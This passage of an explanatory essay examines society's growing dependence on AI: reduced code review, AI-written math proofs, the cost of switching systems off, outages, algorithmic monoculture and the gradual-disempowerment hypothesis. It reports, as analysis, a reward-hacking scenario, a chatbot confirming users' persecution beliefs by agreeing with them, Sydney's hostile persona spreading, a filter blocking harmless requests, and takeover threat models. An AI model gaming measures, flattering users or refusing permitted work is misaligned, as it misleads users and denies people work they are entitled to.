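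The company reached its target in ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the starting level. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself raised output by a factor of 1.46. They found little sign that people had gamed the target, since the typical pull request got larger and developers worked only slightly more days.

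The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If these percentages cover the same months as the totals, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
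|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewed many of these, and the share of pull requests it reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

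Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The share of all pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

A flat revert rate could mean that quality held up, or that people were noticing fewer of the faults. An engineer reverts a change only after someone finds something wrong with it:

reverts = faulty changes × share of them that someone notices and undoes

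Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and engineers undo half of those, so the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 4% but engineers undo only a quarter of those, the revert rate is still 1%. The share of changes that leave a fault in the product, however, has tripled from 1% to 3%.

Other evidence from the company is also hard to interpret. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs. Developers might have been introducing more bugs, or they might finally have had time to fix old ones. But after merging a change labelled as AI-written, they were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

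The researchers measured human review directly, and it clearly declined. A sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, since customers complain about a broken product whether or not anyone reviewed its code. The paper by He and colleagues draws the same conclusion, but warns that its measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. An AI reviewer may also catch more than a busy colleague who approves a change without comment. To find out, the company could have experienced engineers carefully examine a random sample of unreviewed changes and a sample from before the AI tools arrived, then compare the number of faults.

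*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

### Cognitive debt

Code review also teaches colleagues how the program works, so a team that reviews less may understand less, even if the code is just as good. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of understanding "cognitive debt". It resembles Zittrain's intellectual debt but is easier to fix, because programmers know the language the code is written in and can work out what it does if they have time. They may not have time when a payment system fails at midnight and the engineer on call has never seen its code.

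Research on whether AI leads to this kind of debt is mixed. He and colleagues cite one study in which developers who used AI understood their code less well and felt less ownership of it. This fits Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers who used AI scored lower on a quiz. But He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over other people's AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain than code written without AI. If that result holds up, a team could regain its understanding of AI-written code about as easily as it learns code written by strangers.

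Companies measure how much code AI writes far more often than they measure how much of it their staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing staff's understanding with something like an oral exam, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If 5% would fail, auditors would need about 90 audits for the same chance.

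### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians now face a similar volume of work, but they have a much better way to check some of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

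Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. For example, we can prove that adding two even numbers gives an even number. An even number is twice a whole number, so we can call the two numbers 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is also twice a whole number. Lean checks that each step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or something already proved, and rejects the proof if even one step doesn't. It can do this for millions of steps.

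We can therefore be certain that a proof is correct even if no one understands it. Someone who follows a list of directions out of a maze knows that the directions work, but may not know why those turns were right. Mathematicians want to know why a proof works because the idea behind it often helps them with another problem. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

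Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal definition of "prime" accidentally includes every positive whole number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus another positive whole number (100 = 1 + 99), and Lean will accept it. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

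In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who studied the paper were reading an argument that the computer had not checked.

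### Results without a formal proof

In August, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from one of its models, each with a formal proof in Lean, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). By October, it was publishing results faster than it was formalising them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in the larger release had a Lean proof.

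A language model can write a wrong proof as fluently as a right one, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error, such as a plus where there should be a minus, had invalidated an argument in one paper, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts.

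Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no formal proof. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each one would take more than eight years. The backlog may shrink, because mathematicians can share the work and OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, but it could also grow if the next release is larger.

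### Work that has no proof checker

Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want to prove. Programmers can sometimes do this too. A program that sorts a list should return the same items in the right order, and engineers can prove that it does so for every possible list, whereas tests only try some of them. The Rust compiler gives a more limited guarantee, ruling out certain memory errors in all but about 4% of Bun's code. Neither method would help much in checking whether customers will find a website easy to use, because nobody can define "easy to use" precisely enough.

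Most other work is less like mathematics. The American analyst could not have used a proof checker to find out what the Chinese ship was carrying, because logic alone can't establish a fact like that. A doctor's letter or a legal contract can be consistent and still be wrong about the patient or the deal. Mistakes in this kind of work can also take a long time to appear. A lawyer could ask a language model for fifty contracts in an afternoon, but a badly worded clause might cause no trouble until the two companies disagreed about it years later.

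## What makes a system hard to switch off once people depend on it?

Switching off an AI system may do too much damage to an organisation that depends on it, even when the system has a serious fault. This can be true even if the organisation has the legal right to stop using the system and an administrator who can switch it off in seconds.

Suppose an insurer starts using an AI system to decide claims for damaged homes. In the first month, the staff who used to decide claims still work there, so they can take over the next morning if the system goes wrong. Five years later, most of them have left and the rest are out of practice. The company has rewritten its procedures around the system. Customers send photographs instead of waiting for an inspector, and their policies guarantee a decision within an hour, which no team of people could manage. Rival insurers offer the same guarantee, so customers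 who have to wait three weeks may leave. Other programs now rely on the system's decisions, including one that pays builders and one that estimates how much cash the company will need next month.

The insurer has lost its fallback, a tested way of doing the job without the AI system. The fallback disappeared as people retired and the company changed its forms, without anyone having to decide to get rid of it.

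### The cost of stopping

A simple model shows why this matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A manager stops a system if:

expected harm from continuing > cost of stopping

The cost of stopping depends largely on how long the organisation needs to get a fallback working:

cost of stopping = loss per day × days until the fallback works

Suppose the insurer loses $100,000 for every day without its system. If experienced staff can take over fully within 10 days, stopping costs $1 million. If the company has to hire and train new people for 200 days, stopping costs $20 million. The manager will now tolerate twenty times as much expected harm, although the system is no safer than before. If the accident she fears would cost $100 million, she will stop the system when the chance of it passes 20%, instead of 1% as before.

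She may also leave out harm to other people. If the insurer would pay for only half of the damage, she keeps the system running until the total expected harm reaches $40 million.

Letting the fallback decay can also look sensible. Suppose a trained reserve team costs $500,000 a year and would save the company $19 million if it ever had to stop the system. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the expected annual saving is $380,000, so the team seems to be a waste of money. At 5%, the expected saving is $950,000 and the team is well worth its cost. The manager doesn't know the true chance, and each year in which the system doesn't have to be stopped makes the lower figure easier to believe.

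In the model, managers can only stop the system entirely or leave it running, but in practice they often have other options. The insurer could have people handle only its largest claims, which would cost much less than stopping the system altogether.

### When AI services go down

Outages provide some evidence of what people lose when a system stops, because they take it away from people who had not planned to give it up. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of outages from January 2025 to October 2026. In that time, 17 companies that develop AI models had 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day. OpenAI's disruptions totaled 887 hours and Anthropic's 838, each a little over 5% of the period, though a disruption doesn't always stop the whole service.

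Wu then studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. Ethereum records both the release of a new program and the trades it makes, so Wu could see whether an outage affected either. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to about 67% of normal (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%). Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123% of normal. The four-day average is about 85%, so programmers seem to have caught up on some, but not all, of the work.

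Programs that were already running kept trading during the outages. Trading that exploits price differences between markets, which is a common kind, continued at 99% of its usual rate. These programs act within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a language model. (Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did fall, but Wu couldn't establish why.) A trading firm that uses AI only to write its programs can therefore go a day without it and lose little, but a firm that needed AI for each trade would have to stop trading at once.

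Ethereum doesn't record who uses AI or who switches to another supplier during an outage, so Wu can't tell how much switching there was. The drop in new programs already reflects any switching.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a small study of ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, who were asked to work without the models for four days. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards. One stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. Another said she wouldn't have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Several felt that they understood their work better without AI.

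The researchers chose these people because they depended on language models, so other workers would probably cope better. But the participants also knew that they would get the models back within days, so they could easily postpone tasks, which an organisation that stopped using AI permanently couldn't do.

Other evidence suggests that people can lose AI without much trouble. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents had worked faster with an AI assistant for several months. They kept up their pace when the assistant went down, apparently because they had learned from it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, although they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers produced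 more and better work during the ban.

ChatGPT was only a few months old when Italy's programmers lost access to it, so they could still work as they had before, and companies had hardly begun to replace staff or rewrite procedures around it. The study also covered only a short period, as *Beyond Code* (2025) notes.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all customers. Kharisma's *Claude Fable 5 is back* (2026) says that the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

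There is little sign that much work stopped. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including through Vercel, which offers models from many developers (Vercel, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). One developer describes moving work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, without any project stalling (*Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). That account is weak evidence, partly because it describes using the withdrawn model for six days before the shutdown, when it had been public for only three. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers had a fallback, how much work they lost or how quickly they moved to another supplier.

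Three days is too short for a company to reorganise itself around a model, so the suspension gives little evidence of how disruptive it would be to withdraw one that companies have used for years. But it shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model within hours, and that customers may cope fairly easily if they have a close substitute.

The suspension also exposed a gap in companies' plans for continuity and supplier risk, which, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), had not covered a withdrawal required by law. A supplier's engineers can repair its computers when they fail, but they can't lift a government order.

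When customers got the product back, Anthropic had also added a filter that blocked more requests, including some harmless ones. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the testing group BridgeMind measured a drop in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently verified this. Anthropic also planned to make subscribers pay for each use from 8 July, then postponed the change after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). A business that no longer has a fallback has to accept such changes or the disruption of stopping.

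### One faulty update

A failure can do much more damage when many organisations rely on the same product. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. The fault had nothing to do with AI. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

But many of those machines belonged to large organisations that millions of people relied on. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the update disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The update affected every airline on the list and about 75% of the top healthcare organisations and banks.

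Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates average losses of $6 million for manufacturers and $143 million for airlines, and expects insurance to cover no more than 10–20% of the total. These are rough figures from a company that sells insurance, published five days after the CrowdStrike failure. Fortune reported that Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million.

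Each company may have had good reasons to choose CrowdStrike, but because so many chose it, their computers failed on the same day. If one airline's computers fail, some of its passengers can fly with another, but this is much harder when the same fault hits every large airline. Recovery took longer in industries that relied on physical computers, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*.

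### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety of wheat can lose their crops to a single disease. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a similar situation in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if nothing breaks down and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

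In a simplified example, two firms each want to hire one person, and only one of the many applicants is excellent. The firms choose in a random order. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent. A commercial algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. If a recruiter or the algorithm doesn't rank her first, she is too far down that list for a firm using it to hire her.

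If both firms use their own recruiters, the chance that one of them hires her is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. If both use the algorithm, it is only 80%, because when the algorithm misses her, both firms do. Each firm's own chance of hiring her is:

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

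A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if neither used it. A firm that stopped alone would drop to 36%, so both would have to stop together to be better off.

This only happens when the algorithm is moderately better than the recruiters. If it ranked the excellent applicant first 90% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by using their own recruiters.

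### Do different models make different mistakes?

Companies could avoid a monoculture by using different models, but only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when different companies had developed them.

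Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer often seems more plausible than the others. People would probably also agree more than a third of the time, so comparing models with people would show whether models are unusually alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). But all the firms were filling the same job, and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so good recruiters working independently would have rejected many of them too.

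*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations alone don't show that the models share faults, because sensible forecasters' errors should be correlated anyway. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who gave it a low probability will be wrong in the same direction.

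*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that in simulated financial markets, capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weak models from the same company. It recommends that regulators test how models behave together as well as individually. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in a real market.

Other researchers doubt that monoculture does much harm in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, even though Raghavan helped develop the original theory. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much monoculture can worsen a hiring market and concludes that it poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. These arguments are about the quality of ordinary decisions, so they don't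 address the harm done when an entire industry loses the same service on the same day.

### Competition between suppliers

Having several suppliers helps with outages. If each of two services is down 5% of the time, a company that uses only one loses about 438 hours a year. A company that can switch immediately between them loses service only when both are down, which is about 22 hours a year if the outages are independent.

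Different AI services can fail at the same time, because AI companies often rent computers and network services from the same firms. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Among the disruptions in Wu's registry with a stated cause, 27% came from problems at cloud companies. However, 95% of the suppliers' reports gave no cause, so the true share could be quite different.

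Competition also makes it cheaper to stop using a particular model. Suppose the insurer can move its claims to another company's model in two days. Stopping the current one then costs $200,000 instead of $20 million, so the manager can afford to stop it at the first sign of serious trouble. A regulator could also withdraw a dangerous model without halting the industry.

But the insurer would still lose $20 million if it had to decide claims without any AI. Easy switching may even increase that loss, because a company with two AI suppliers has less reason to pay for a trained reserve team. Similarly, when one participant in the study by Oh and colleagues needed another opinion, she preferred to switch from ChatGPT to Grok, a rival chatbot, instead of asking a person.

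Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean permanently losing control, because people may still have the authority to change the arrangement and a replacement for the system. For an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, a second model is a good replacement if the first supplier goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. But if both models undervalue the same kind of storm damage, the insurer needs people who can still decide a claim.

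## Could people lose control of society gradually, without any AI seizing it?

An insurer that can no longer decide claims without AI has lost control of one part of its business. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of whole societies in a similar way. They think that as AI replaces people in one institution after another, people's influence could shrink until they can't get it back, even if no AI system seizes power or malfunctions. David Krueger, one of the researchers, had previously objected to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse.

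### How the argument works

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and governments broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. This is partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. It is also because these institutions can't run without people's work and cooperation.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike is no threat to a company that doesn't need workers.
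4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as selling addictive products, and AI may be better at earning those rewards.
5. Harm spreads from one institution to another, for example when companies use their profits to influence governments.
6. People could end up with too few resources and too little influence to change anything, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much people gain from being needed, because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need them. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to build schools if his country depends on engineers and taxpayers. If AI did the engineering and AI companies paid the taxes, he would lose that reason.

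The economic part of the argument is that companies grow coffee and build houses because people can pay for them, and most people can pay because they work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, most of the money would go elsewhere. Companies that kept people in charge could lose business to faster rivals. Students might also stop learning trades that they expected AI to take over, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI.

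People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they control 90% of an economy that produces $100 trillion a year. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 10%, they have $100 trillion instead of $90 trillion, but little say over the other $900 trillion. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. If necessities tripled in price, $100 trillion would buy only what $33 trillion buys now.

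One objection is that people would still own the AI companies, so the owners would keep control, even though this could lead to extreme inequality. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may have to leave decisions to AI because it works too fast for them to oversee. They also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power, but in that case power passed to other people.

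### Culture and the state

The spread of harmful ideas has always had a limit, because a community that adopts a sufficiently destructive one eventually fails and the idea loses its followers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit by producing and spreading ideas without people.

An early example of behaviour passing from one AI system to another is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these posts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. However, people spread this behaviour because they found it entertaining, and it did little harm.

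Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers have to be careful because they know soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could take over much of the work of officials and soldiers, and help a government stop protests before they grow. The best historical evidence of what happens when governments need people less comes from "rentier states", which get much of their income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can often ignore the public.

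The comparison with oil states could overstate or understate the risk. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a government no longer depends on taxpayers. But an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a government that could replace them with AI would have even less reason to listen to anyone.

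Institutions may not reliably correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens would depend on the government for money when it no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence politicians and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so this case also shows that a wealthy industry can delay a correction without preventing it.

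### What it means to lose control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often discuss losing control without defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

This definition leads to four requirements. For example, a town that wants clean drinking water must be able to choose a standard and change it later. It needs a way to test the water, decide what to do and carry out repairs. It needs enough engineers and equipment to cope if several pipes burst at once. And the water company's goals can't conflict too much with the town's.

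On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court, judges may be unable to reach fair verdicts, even though no AI system runs the court. Loss of control can also be limited to some people or some parts of society. A government may still control an economy in which most citizens have lost their say, and a town may lose control of its buses but not its budget.

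Chin and colleagues say that people have been losing control in this broad sense for a long time, which is true but makes the idea too wide for the question here. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about something permanent and much larger than a bad election result or a wave of unemployment. Their hypothesis would come true only if people as a whole became unable to set goals for society's main institutions and get results, and also unable to regain that ability.

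### Three similar ideas

Several other writers have described slow disasters involving AI. Their scenarios can happen together, but they differ in what goes wrong. A city that runs most of its services with AI can illustrate the differences.

The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes machine learning making people much better at getting "what we can measure", with slow but catastrophic results. For example, a city might ask its AI to reduce crime, measure success by reported crimes, and get a system that discourages people from reporting them. This is reward hacking on a large scale. The city's services still respond to instructions, but the instructions leave out what people care about. Gradual disempowerment is different because people could have the right measure and still lose the power to insist on it.

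*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* explains the story as a widening gap between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Its author doubted that this was likely enough to worry about, but called none of the objections decisive. Christiano later said more about why people might be unable to correct the problem. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he described a collective system much more powerful than people, in which almost everyone "doing anything in the world", including many AI systems, would oppose undoing the changes. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he suggested that very few humans might understand the most important fields by then.

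Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika described "enfeeblement" in their 2022 paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. People hand over so many important tasks to AI that they lose the know-how to govern themselves, as in the film *WALL-E*. In the city, this would mean that nobody at the town hall could write a budget or run the water supply without AI. Enfeeblement is deskilling and never-skilling across a whole society. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen even if everyone kept their skills, because nobody would need to hire them.

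The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic trouble, together weaken a society until some event makes it collapse. After years of fraud and hacking, the city's residents might stop believing official warnings and ignore one about a flood. This differs from disempowerment, which could happen even in a city with excellent flood defences and no crime.

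*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two ideas. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that ends in a triggering event, and its example is AI displacing workers until they can't afford to live. It is useful to keep the two ideas separate because they call for different remedies. Better backup systems could protect the city from collapse, but they wouldn't give residents any more say in how it was run.

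### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of people losing control to AI, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals. It used Claude to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They say a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if a woman asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother, it could wrongly convince her that he has always hated her, tell her he is a bad person, or write a cruel message that she sends and later regrets.

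The researchers couldn't see what most people did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the conversation's potential to disempower someone. They also looked for signs that this had already happened, such as a user saying she regretted a message.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
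| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The chatbot caused trouble more often by agreeing with users than by making things up. In some conversations, it confirmed elaborate beliefs about being watched or persecuted. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

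The rates are rough. On a four-level scale, Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but one level can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe". The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If Claude had wrongly rated one in 3,000 of all the conversations as severe, 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The rate of conversations with signs of actual harm could also be too low, since people may not return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

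Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than average, so training a chatbot to get good ratings might encourage the problem. However, when the researchers tested a scoring model of the kind companies use in training, it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

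The study suggests that chatbots harm a small share of users, which could still be a lot of people. It is much weaker evidence about control of society. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis is mainly about companies and governments that no longer need people, whereas the study looked at consumers' private conversations. A woman could understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values, yet have no influence because no employer needs her work and her government doesn't need her taxes. The study also didn't compare chatbot users with people who took advice from friends, newspapers or horoscopes, so it doesn't show whether chatbots do more harm than the bad advice societies have already survived.

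Sharma and colleagues suggest that people working with AI will probably compete with other people before AI competes alone. If these teams are faster but their work reflects human values less faithfully, it could gradually displace other people's work. They didn't test this. They also say that deferring to AI or losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering, since someone who navigates by GPS instead of the stars can still go where she wants.

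### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios treat society as far too passive. According to Jedlička, the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In their accounts, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. But a loss can also make people angry enough to prevent the next one. For example, workers who lose their jobs may blame AI, join together and elect a government that restricts it.

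People would have to interpret what is happening before they could gradually lose control of society, and their beliefs can change the outcome. A healthy bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A prediction can also turn out false because people believe it. If enough people expect AI to take away their influence, they may act early to stop it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which expectations about advanced AI change society so much that they redirect the technology, perhaps before it arrives.

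People also have to organise. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička expects stronger resistance from today's displaced workers because many are skilled professionals. Other people will depend on AI companies for their income or become attached to AI companions, and they may take the opposite side.

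Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the country's economy. Jedlička therefore expects the speed and results of AI's spread to vary from country to country, which makes one permanent, worldwide loss of influence less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, though he is right that they say little about when it succeeds. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose it, and that countries that restricted AI could fall behind those that didn't. They also think people can still intervene, so they don't treat disempowerment as inevitable.

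Jedlička also concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He offers historical cases as a guide to what might happen, without claiming that AI will follow them. He warns against survivorship bias, because societies that corrected their mistakes in the past may not be able to do so with an AI smarter than people.

I think the disagreement depends largely on timing. The Hollywood strike worked because the studios needed writers. If AI could write every script, a strike would not stop production. People therefore have the most power to resist before AI can replace them, but they may have less reason to do so then. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. Real job losses would probably be more uneven, with some people losing their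 work early, while their friends and relatives still had jobs, savings and votes.

Voting may also give people influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many countries protect their pensions because so many of them vote. But pensioners live in societies that run on other people's work, including counting the votes and carrying out the new government's orders. Nobody knows whether voting would give people as much influence if AI did these jobs.

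### Dependence on earlier technologies

People already depend completely on some technologies. A large city without electricity would soon run short of food and clean water, but the power grid hasn't taken control of the city. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as an ordinary technology, expect people to stay in control of it too.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, leaving people other work to do. The city needs its power company, but the company also needs engineers to run the grid and customers who can pay. If AI could do nearly all of people's work more cheaply, the company might no longer need the city's residents as workers or customers, even though they would still need its power.

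This reply is good, but only if AI does become able to replace people in nearly everything. If people remain better at even a few essential jobs, they keep some bargaining power. Companies and governments would also have to decide to replace people. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people choose whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues would say that competition makes this choice less free, because a company that keeps its workers may go bankrupt. The strength of that pressure depends on how much efficiency is lost by keeping people involved. A government could easily make every company accept a 2% loss, but would struggle to enforce a rule that made its whole economy half as productive as its rivals'.

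### How to test the hypothesis

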